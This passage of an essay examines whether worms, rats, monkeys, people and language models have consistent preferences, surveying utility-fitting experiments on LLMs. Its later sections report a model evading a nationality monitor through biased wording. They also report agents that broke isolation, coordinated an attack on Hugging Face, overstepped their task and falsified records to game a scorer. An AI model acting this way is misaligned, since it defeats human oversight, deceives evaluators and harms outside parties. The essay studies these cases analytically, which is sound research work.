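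A simple mechanism could produce the right response. The worms pumped at nearly the same rate in both foods but varied how long they kept their heads in each stream. Katzen and colleagues propose that some sensory neurons cut a head bend short when the food gets worse, while others extend it when the food gets better. The worm will pass the test as long as the combined effect grows steadily with the relative density of the foods.

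One of these neurons, called AWC, responded strongly to a change from the better food to the worse. Its response was largest when the two foods were equally dense and smaller when either was denser. The response did not track the utility of what the worm ate, the worm's preference, or any other measure of value tested. The recordings covered only this type of neuron, so other neurons could still represent utility, but the proposed mechanism doesn't require them to.

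It is also unclear what the worms would be maximizing. A worm that wanted as much food as possible would feed only in the denser stream, and one that wanted only the better food would feed only in the stream that carried it. But the worms ate a mixture. They may benefit from variety or from checking for something better, but their swinging heads may also make it hard to stay on one side. In that case, the apparent taste for mixed food in the fitted utility function would come from a limitation of the worm's body.

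A worm that follows the proposed rule for head bends would satisfy GARP without comparing bundles, like the program that always spends half its budget on each good. People may satisfy GARP in more complicated ways, since one person in another experiment did so without following the worm's rule. But their consistency alone doesn't show that their brains calculate utilities. Millet, Faumont and colleagues (2025) reported in *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* that worms' choices also resemble those of animals that value food less when it takes more effort to get.

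### Goals and habits

The devaluation test, which the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and colleagues developed in the early 1980s, can show more about why an animal acts. It has three stages:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive, for example by making the rat ill after it eats some.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

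If the lever still delivered the food, the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing no longer brings food it wants. Because the lever delivers none, a rat that presses less than before must be combining two things it learned separately: that the lever brings this food, and that the food is no longer worth having. Psychologists call this behavior *goal-directed*. If the rat keeps pressing as before, they call the behavior a *habit*.

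Rats with moderate training usually press less after devaluation. After much longer training, they often keep pressing for food they would refuse to eat. If we said that these rats had come to value pressing for its own sake, we could describe any habit as a goal. The test avoids this by fixing in advance which outcome the animal is supposed to want.

A robot could take the same test. Suppose somebody disconnects the charger and sends the robot this information. Program B, which drives to the charger wherever it is, would still drive there, because none of its instructions use the information. A robot that predicted its battery level after each move would stay where it was. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents changes what an action brings about, whereas devaluation changes how much the result is worth.

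Passing the devaluation test is better evidence of a preference than passing GARP, because a fixed rule about levers cannot account for it. However, it shows only that an animal's behavior depends on the value of one outcome, not that the animal ranks all outcomes on one scale.

### Neurons that track value

If brains use a single scale, there may be neurons whose activity represents it. In 2006, the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported such neurons in monkeys choosing between juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, researchers infer that a drop of A is worth three times as much to it as a drop of B. They can then look for neurons that fire in proportion to these values.

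Such neurons exist in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups of them. *Offer value* cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, *chosen juice* cells track which juice the monkey takes, and *chosen value* cells track the value of that juice. According to *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, their activity reflects the goods and not the movements the monkey makes to get them.

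These cells are closer to a desire than the maze network's cheese channels, which registered only where the cheese was. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a 2025 review, describes neurons in this region that respond to an odor associated with a juice. Their response to the reward weakens after the animal has drunk its fill of that juice, as we would expect if they tracked the juice's current value to the animal.

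But an offer value cell's response to a given value also depends on the range of values on offer. Its firing rate rises only half as much for four drops of juice when the monkey can get up to eight as it does when four is the maximum. If the brain just compared the firing rates for two juices, offering larger amounts of one would weaken the monkey's preference for it. Changing the range doesn't affect the monkey's preferences, so some other part of the circuit must correct for the change. We therefore can't read a utility from a cell's firing rate without knowing how the rest of the brain uses that rate.

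In humans, brain scans show similar signals in the neighboring ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where activity tracks how much people will pay for foods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions whether the brain has a common currency of value, but also summarizes the evidence for one. The same regions respond to money, pleasant smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenery. When people trade money for a look at attractive faces, activity in part of the region tracks their rate of exchange. But a scan averages over many neurons, so different cells in the same region could be responding to money and to faces.

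### Changing the activity

A neuron may track value without affecting what an animal chooses. In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues tested whether neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choices by passing electric current through that region in monkeys. Weak currents biased the monkeys' choices in predictable directions, as if the current had raised the value of particular offers. Stronger currents made the choices more erratic. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites stimulation experiments as evidence that the values in this region are causally linked to choices.

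Experiments on rodents have produced conflicting evidence. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and the rats chose between foods as before. The group had earlier found the same for the outer part. The inactivation itself worked, since it disrupted a different task in which rats had to work harder and harder for each reward.

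Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found the opposite in mice. When they switched off the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the relative values of the juices changed erratically and choices became more variable. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed activity in both the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsomedial striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, to make economic choices.

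One possible explanation is that the orbitofrontal cortex matters only for some choices. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals don't need it for simple choices between options whose values they have directly experienced. They favor the view that the region represents the structure of a task, which helps an animal predict outcomes, including how valuable they will be. On this view, other parts of the brain can guide familiar choices without it.

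### Choosing without calculating values

Hayden and Niv (2021) go further in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, proposing that the brain may not represent economic value at all. In economics, value summarizes choices, so any procedure that produces orderly choices will seem to be guided by value. A neuron whose activity correlates with value in one task may be responding to something else that varies with value there, such as how much attention an option attracts.

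Their alternative is that animals learn directly what to do. In a simple version, a reward strengthens whatever tendency produced the last action, and a disappointing result weakens it. An animal that learns this way will come to choose the better juice, although it stores only tendencies to act and no estimate of what each juice is worth. People may also use shortcuts, such as picking the option that is best on the most important feature. Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects seem to have used different shortcuts for choosing and for pricing.

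The stimulation experiments answer part of this argument, because altering a mere by-product of choosing would not bias choices. But they don't show that the altered activity represented value, since strengthening a tendency to take one juice could have a similar effect. Devaluation is harder to explain with learned tendencies alone, because the rat changes its behavior before it could learn that pressing is now pointless. So at least some choices must depend on predicting the outcome and assessing its worth. That assessment may be specific to the situation rather than based on one scale that covers everything.

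The value theory still has strong support. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* notes that models built from the three groups of cells can generate value-based decisions. This shows that such a mechanism could work, though not that the brain makes all its decisions this way.

### A rational agent inside the person

Many economists interpret the evidence as a utility function plus errors. On this reading, a person has consistent underlying preferences, but limited attention, memory or self-control distorts their choices. To find those preferences, economists would only need to remove the distortions, which Infante and colleagues call *preference purification*.

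Sometimes this is reasonable. If several companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, we can safely say that a customer who fails to pick the cheapest has made a mistake. But in one experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others first received the mug and could then sell it. Both groups would leave with either the mug or the money, yet the median value was $3.12 for the students who chose and $7.12 for those who sold. The difference seems irrational, but the choices don't show which price is the mistake. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since either price could be the true one if we assume a suitable bias.

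Economists have tried to identify the bias with *prospect theory*, in which people replace each probability p with a decision weight w(p). The theory allows the usual choices in the Allais problem if

w(1.00) − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

An extra percentage point of probability matters more to people when it makes a nearly certain prize certain than when it raises a small chance. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed that a doctor treating an unconscious patient could use the patient's earlier survey answers to estimate the weights the patient gives to probabilities. The doctor would then replace those weights with the actual probabilities and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

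Infante and colleagues object that unusual weights are not evidence of a mistake about probabilities. People who face the Allais problem have just read the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. They seem to have misjudged them only when their choices are compared with expected utility, and nobody has shown that they were trying to calculate that.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification wrongly assumes each person contains a perfectly rational agent, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with unlimited intelligence, information, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but these facts may not determine which is better overall.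 If they don't, he can take whichever is more prominent without making an error in reasoning, so his choices can depend on the display as much as Joe's do.

SuperReasoner has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. He could fill it by adopting an arbitrary ranking of cake and fruit, but we wouldn't learn anything from that about what Joe had wanted all along. Savage's change of mind is open to the same objection. He settled the conflict by considering a third choice that he felt more confident about. Another person might start from Gamble 4 and revise the first choice instead.

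*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends purification by distinguishing *procedural* rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from *structural* rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. We can describe purified preferences as ones that fit together, without supposing that an ideal reasoner inside the person already holds them. However, if several consistent sets of preferences are equally close to what a person has chosen and said, we still need a reason to pick one.

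Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest procedure they call *regularization*. An economist who maps unemployment has to give each job seeker one home address, though some have two homes and others have none. The map can be useful even if some addresses are arbitrary. Similarly, a doctor may need a consistent set of preferences to choose a treatment, but shouldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

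### Preferences built on the spot and competing systems

The results on bets and mugs fit better with the view that people construct many of their preferences at the moment of choice. Different questions draw attention to different features, and people combine those features into an answer. This explains why reversals follow a pattern, why they persist when people are careful and play for money, and why pointing out a conflict doesn't reveal which answer to change. Constructed preferences need not be arbitrary. Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects wanted to win money in both tasks, and the Dutch participants were fairly consistent when the question stayed the same.

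Another possibility is that several systems in the brain compete to control behavior. The strongest evidence for this comes from the devaluation experiments, where the length of training influences whether a rat acts on how much it currently values the food or out of habit. Hunger can have a similar effect on people. In a workplace experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, employees chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most were hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same.

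Some economists model such behavior as a contest between a far-sighted system and a short-sighted one, each with its own utility function. This may describe a person who repeatedly tries and fails to quit a drug. But Infante and colleagues doubt that the reflective system could be the rational agent that purification requires. It probably evolved later than the automatic system and may mainly help with problems that system can't solve. There is no reason to expect it to have complete and consistent preferences of its own.

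The last two readings are compatible, because each system could construct its preferences when it needs them. Both also predict more than a single utility function with random errors does. An observer who knows only which bets a person chooses will often be wrong about the prices that person names. An observer who also knows that people start from the prize when they name a price can predict which bets they will overprice. Similarly, an observer who knows how long a rat has trained can predict whether it will keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

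## Whether language models have preferences

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to study than people or rats. An experimenter can put the same choice to a model thousands of times, in any wording, and the model answers each time with no memory of its earlier answers. Since 2025 several teams have used such experiments to test whether a single utility function fits a model's choices.

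### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) assembled 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which state it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They asked each question several times in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

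To turn these frequencies into utilities, they used a formula that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a model chooses a parrot over a mug in 84 percent of trials, and the mug over a pen in 84 percent. If every outcome has a variance of ½, the means for the parrot, mug and pen must be 1 apart, for example 2, 1 and 0, because Φ(1) ≈ 0.84. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the parrot over the pen in Φ(2) ≈ 98 percent of trials. If the model did so in only 60 percent, no choice of variances would make the formula fit.

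The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs but have only 500 means and 500 variances, so a good fit is not guaranteed. Mazeika and colleagues also checked the fitted utilities against comparisons they had left out of the fitting. Across 23 models, the utilities predicted choices better for the more capable ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

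In the more capable models, the fitted utility of a gamble was also closer to its expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by probability. This held even when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, as with an election. When a question had no fixed list of answers, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

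Some of the utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues compared lives in different countries by fitting curves in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of people. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o would have traded about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. More capable models also gave lower utility to futures in which someone had reversed the models' strongest preferences.

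Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". But they ask the model to choose between two outcomes without letting it answer that it has no preference. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the experimenter averages over both orders of the options, and so will a model that is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Making one option slightly better can help distinguish these cases, because only the indifferent model should then start to favor that option.

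### Improving one option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took statements from the *Utility Engineering* list and had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of each. A series about press freedom, for example, might run from a ban on all newspapers to strong legal protection for journalists. After human reviewers and a second AI model had checked the series, 100 remained. They then compared each of the seven versions in a series with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers the fourth version to an unrelated statement, it should also prefer the fifth version to that statement. A model passed for a given series and statement if its win rate never fell from one version to the next better one.

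The 16 model configurations passed 59.5 percent of the time on average, with scores from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. Seven different win rates in random order would pass once in 5,040 times, so the choices were far from random. The failures don't come from confusion about which version is better, since models chose the better one about 97 percent of the time when they compared two versions of the same statement directly.

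The scores are a poor guide to which model is most coherent, because a win rate that never changes also passes, so a model that rejected all seven versions every time would score 100 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on had the highest score, but its average win rate barely rose from the worst version to the best. GLM-4.5 Base had the lowest score, but the researchers read its probabilities directly instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip made it fail. Its win rates otherwise rose about as smoothly as those of the best models.

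Comparisons within a model family are more informative. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by 9. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini both with and without reasoning. This counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale, but developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

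Pass rates also varied by subject. With reasoning turned on, models passed 89 percent of the time on statements about life and species, but only 43 percent on religion and 39 percent on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from.

### One noisy ranking or several rankings

If the training text contains conflicting values, a model might switch between several consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this idea on seven open-weight models. Given two options, the models judged which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit.

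Suppose a model chooses A over B in 80 percent of trials and B over C in 70 percent. If its choices come from one ranking plus the same amount of random noise for every option, it must choose A over C in at least 80 percent of trials. Chawla and colleagues found violations of this rule that were too large to be sampling error in nearly every combination of model and task. The violations persisted when they kept the wording and order of the options fixed.

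Some of these violations don't count against the utilities in *Utility Engineering*, because Thurstone's formula there allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of ½, ½ and 15½, the formula gives 84 percent for A over B, 60 percent for B over C, and only 69 percent for A over C. But no choice of means and variances can produce a cycle of majority choices, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced one. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

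Several rankings together can produce such a cycle even if each is transitive. Suppose a model follows one of three rankings with equal probability: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It will choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. Ranking *k* gives each option *i* a score θ_ik, and when the model follows that ranking, it chooses *i* over *j* with probability

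p = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + e^−(θ_ik − θ_jk)),

where α_k is the probability of choosing at random. The mixture predicted left-out choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, and the gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which protected children and pregnant women at the expense of executives and criminals. It was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for a sample of human answers.

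Chawla and colleagues call this picture a "parliament of thoughts", but the results on factual questions are a reason for caution. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about three rankings to account for its answers about city populations. Denver was the third-largest of the 50 cities in two of them and 41st in the most common one. The researchers attribute the factual results to confusion about particular items, so a moral ranking recovered in the same way could also reflect confusion rather than a separate system of values. They add that correlated noise could look like several rankings, and that nobody has checked the rankings against what happens inside the models.

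### Choices between investments

The most orderly results come from choices that involve only two numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk.

A language model gives every possible next token, or fragment of text, a score called a *logit*. By default, it then picks a token with a probability proportional to e raised to that score. Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model in which a person's utilities vary at random. The logits for "A" and "B" then correspond to utilities. Alone, this result is as uninformative as the theorem that every policy maximizes some utility function, because it also holds for the tokens a model picks when asked for the capital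 of France. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behaved like stable preferences. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the twelve models, where 1 is perfect.

| Property | What it requires | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treating two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
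| Monotonicity | Preferring more return and less risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Responding smoothly to gradual changes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Avoiding cycles | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models did poorly on reflexivity because they tend to favor one position in the list. For most other tests, Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by swapping the portfolios. If label A leads by 3 points in one order and trails by 1 in the other, half of that 4-point difference is the preference for the portfolio, and the remaining point is a bonus for the label. Position rarely matters when one portfolio is much better, but it can decide between two that are nearly equal. Similarly, adding a bad third option usually changed how strongly a model preferred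 one portfolio to another, but not which one it preferred.

All twelve models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe their choices with the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures the aversion to risk. Estimates of β ranged from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Consider a portfolio with a return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20, and another with 12 percent and 35. With β = 0.003, the second has the higher utility, 7.9 against 6.6. With β = 0.011, the first does, 2.9 against −3.1. Someone who leaves the choice to a model may therefore get a different portfolio depending on which company made it.

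### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A utility function that fits choices between descriptions may not predict anything else a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) first repeated the fitting procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different countries, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and kind of outcome.

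They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges, who didn't know which outcome each entry was written for, picked the better entry.

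| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and the models did no better work when the prize was saving 1,000 people than when there was no prize. The second comparison rules out the explanation that the models were already doing their best or that the judges couldn't detect an improvement. The last comparison shows that a stated consequence can affect the quality of the work, although the researchers chose outcomes that training had probably taught the models to avoid.

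Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences do not act as incentives. That is the most natural reading, but a person who doubted that the sponsor would keep its word wouldn't try harder either. The result depends on both the preference and the belief that good work will bring about the outcome, and the experiment measured only the preference. Zhou and Ackerman also mention an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted the donations they recommended and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

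The choice experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. A single utility function summarizes well how a model usually answers one kind of question, but it misses patterns that appear when experimenters examine particular triples of options, improve an option slightly or add an irrelevant one. It may also predict little of what the model does when nobody is asking it to choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students showed a similar mismatch between their prices and their choices. But the students clearly wanted money in both tasks, whereas the outcomes that ranked highest in the models' choices had no visible effect on the models' writing.

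### Signs of value inside the network

If a model stores something like a utility, researchers might find it in its activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes, the simple predictors also used on the Sokoban network, to estimate an outcome's utility from a model's activity as it processes a description of that outcome. In the larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities fitted directly to those choices.

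As with the neurons that track value, this doesn't show that the information guides choices. A probe could do well by detecting how many lives an outcome saves, even if the network uses that number for something other than choosing. A better test would be to edit the activity, as in the Sokoban research on plans, so that the probe reads a higher utility for one outcome. If the information guides choices, the model should then choose that outcome more often and work harder for it.

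Retraining a model can change its choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios outside the training data. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two values of β, one nearly risk-neutral and one more cautious, and its choices closely matched both targets. But training can alter many parts of a network at once, so these results don't locate a stored utility.

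### Weights, character or role

If a language model has preferences, it is unclear what has them. The *weights*, the numbers set during training, stay the same from one conversation to the next, but they don't determine a single utility function. Mazeika and colleagues used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, to simulate the choices of more than 30 politicians and party representatives, and the resulting utilities clearly separated left from right. In Armstrong's terms, the weights are partly like the algorithm "go to square *u*", with the prompt supplying *u*.

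A second candidate is the character that developers train a model to adopt, usually a helpful and honest assistant. Ajayi and colleagues review two views of such characters. On the first, a model has learned to imitate the many people in its training text and is always playing some role. On the second, the trained character is more than a role, because researchers have found stable patterns in the network that correspond to it and affect many kinds of behavior. When a model hasn't been told to play a role, its choices presumably belong to this character.

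The third candidate is the role a prompt assigns. Andrews recommends choosing one role for each set of questions and testing consistency only within it, since a weather forecaster and an economist don't have to agree. Roles may also affect how consistent a model is. In one experiment Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 divided budgets with almost perfect consistency, with an average efficiency index above 0.997. In another, telling a model it was a biotechnology expert or an economist made violations of GARP much more common.

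To predict behavior, it is best to test whatever stays fixed across the situations of interest. Someone who wants to know how a company's chatbot will answer customers should test the weights together with the company's instructions. If the company rewrites the instructions, the old results may no longer apply. Even this combination may not have a single preference ranking, since Chawla and colleagues found conflicts when they held the prompt constant.

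### Do language agents have desires?

A *language agent* is a program that adds memory and planning to a language model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have desires according to most leading theories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file that describes its goals, and the program adds sentences to the file about what the resident observes. The program passes the relevant sentences to GPT-3.5, which writes a plan for the day and revises it when something unexpected happens.

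One resident, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, went around town inviting everyone, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into the plans. On the dispositional theory, the resident wants the party because it is disposed to do what it believes will bring the party about. The resident also wants the party under interpretationism, because without the goal of a party it would be hard to explain what the day's conversations had in common. Some philosophers add that desires direct attention, and Smallville's program uses a resident's goals to select which observations deserve attention.

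The stored goal also makes these agents a clearer case of having preferences than a language model alone. Replacing the sentence about the party would presumably change what the resident does, just as replacing "charger" with "door" changes where a robot goes if it looks up its target. The same network, GPT-3.5, planned for all the residents, so the desire for a party belongs to the whole agent, including its file, rather than to the network.

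The main objection is that desire requires feeling. On the *hedonic theory*, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If AI systems can't feel anything, they have no desires, even if they can organize parties skillfully. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories of desire require consciousness. They think a person could act from duty without any pleasure, and that we could know an advanced alien species had desires while still wondering whether it was conscious.

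The example of duty is stronger than that of the aliens because it directly separates motivation from pleasure. A defender of the hedonic theory could say that the aliens' behavior is evidence of feelings as well as desires, so doubting the feelings would make us less sure of the desires too. The disagreement matters a great deal for whether we owe these agents anything, but much less for predicting what they will do, because both sides expect the resident to keep planning the party.

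### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

In Smallville, anyone can read the goal in the file. Most language models have no such file, so an observer has to infer both what the model believes and what it wants. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how we can often work out any one of beliefs, desires and actions if we know the other two. With animals, we can usually assume that they want to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer their beliefs from what they do. With language models, we are often unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, so any guess about one depends on a guess about the other.

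In the writing competition, for example, the models' lack of extra effort suggests that they didn't want the prize or didn't believe in the sponsor. We can't determine which from the essays alone.

Asking a model what it prefers is less helpful than asking a person. Smith and colleagues point out that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with the prompt, and that models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role in it. A model that says it wants to escape may be writing what a character in that situation would say. In an ordinary conversation, a model also does little besides produce text, so an observer can't see whether its actions contradict its words.

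Smith and colleagues suggest choosing between explanations of a behavior by varying the situation and watching what changes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner believe that it needs to go out, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is clearly skeptical, the second explanation is more likely. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about a model that had learned to disfavor loan applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, so the model described those applicants in more critical language instead. The model might have been planning to mislead the monitor, or training might have left it with a habit of describing some people harshly.

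They also recommend studying models that act in more realistic settings, where what a model does can conflict with what it says. These cases have more possible explanations but also provide more evidence.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face produced an unusually large amount of such evidence. OpenAI had given the agents a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, drew on about 1,300 transcripts for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts include the agents' *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

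The agents had worked out how to produce the required answers days before the attack, so they did not need to steal them. They kept going because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the answers would have passed. An observer who saw only the agents' actions, and assumed they understood how the scoring worked, might conclude that they enjoyed hacking for its own sake. Given their false belief, their behavior makes sense as an attempt to get a passing score.

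The chains of thought support this reading. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks or access that they could share. When the agents tried to falsify the records of their actions, their reasoning was nearly always about the scorer rather than about hiding from people. Many joined even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious.

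It is harder to tell whether the agents wanted to help one another. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own tasks to collect information for the group, and one described this as altruistic. But many of the volunteers thought they could no longer pass, and their recruiters looked for agents with little time left, so the volunteers had little to lose by helping. Another agent, which still expected to pass, called off a risky experiment after estimating that it had less than a 5 percent chance of being useful and might carry a risk of more than 20 percent. That agent seems to have cared more about its own score than about the group's research.

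Written reasoning is also behavior, and an agent could write one thing and act for another reason. There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning in this case. They wrote openly about cheating, and METR found that they showed little interest in altering their chains of thought even while falsifying other records. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" They were probably not writing for an audience, although their reasoning could still leave out some of what influenced them. The investigators also had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read most of the transcripts, and at least 7 percent of these transcripts contained falsified results, all of which appeared to be small tests.

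A follow-up experiment could distinguish between the remaining explanations. If the agents wanted only to pass, telling them that the scorer ignores transcripts should make them submit their answers and stop. If they also wanted to help the others, some should keep working for the group after securing their own scores. METR couldn't run this experiment because it had no access to the internal OpenAI model behind most of the attack.
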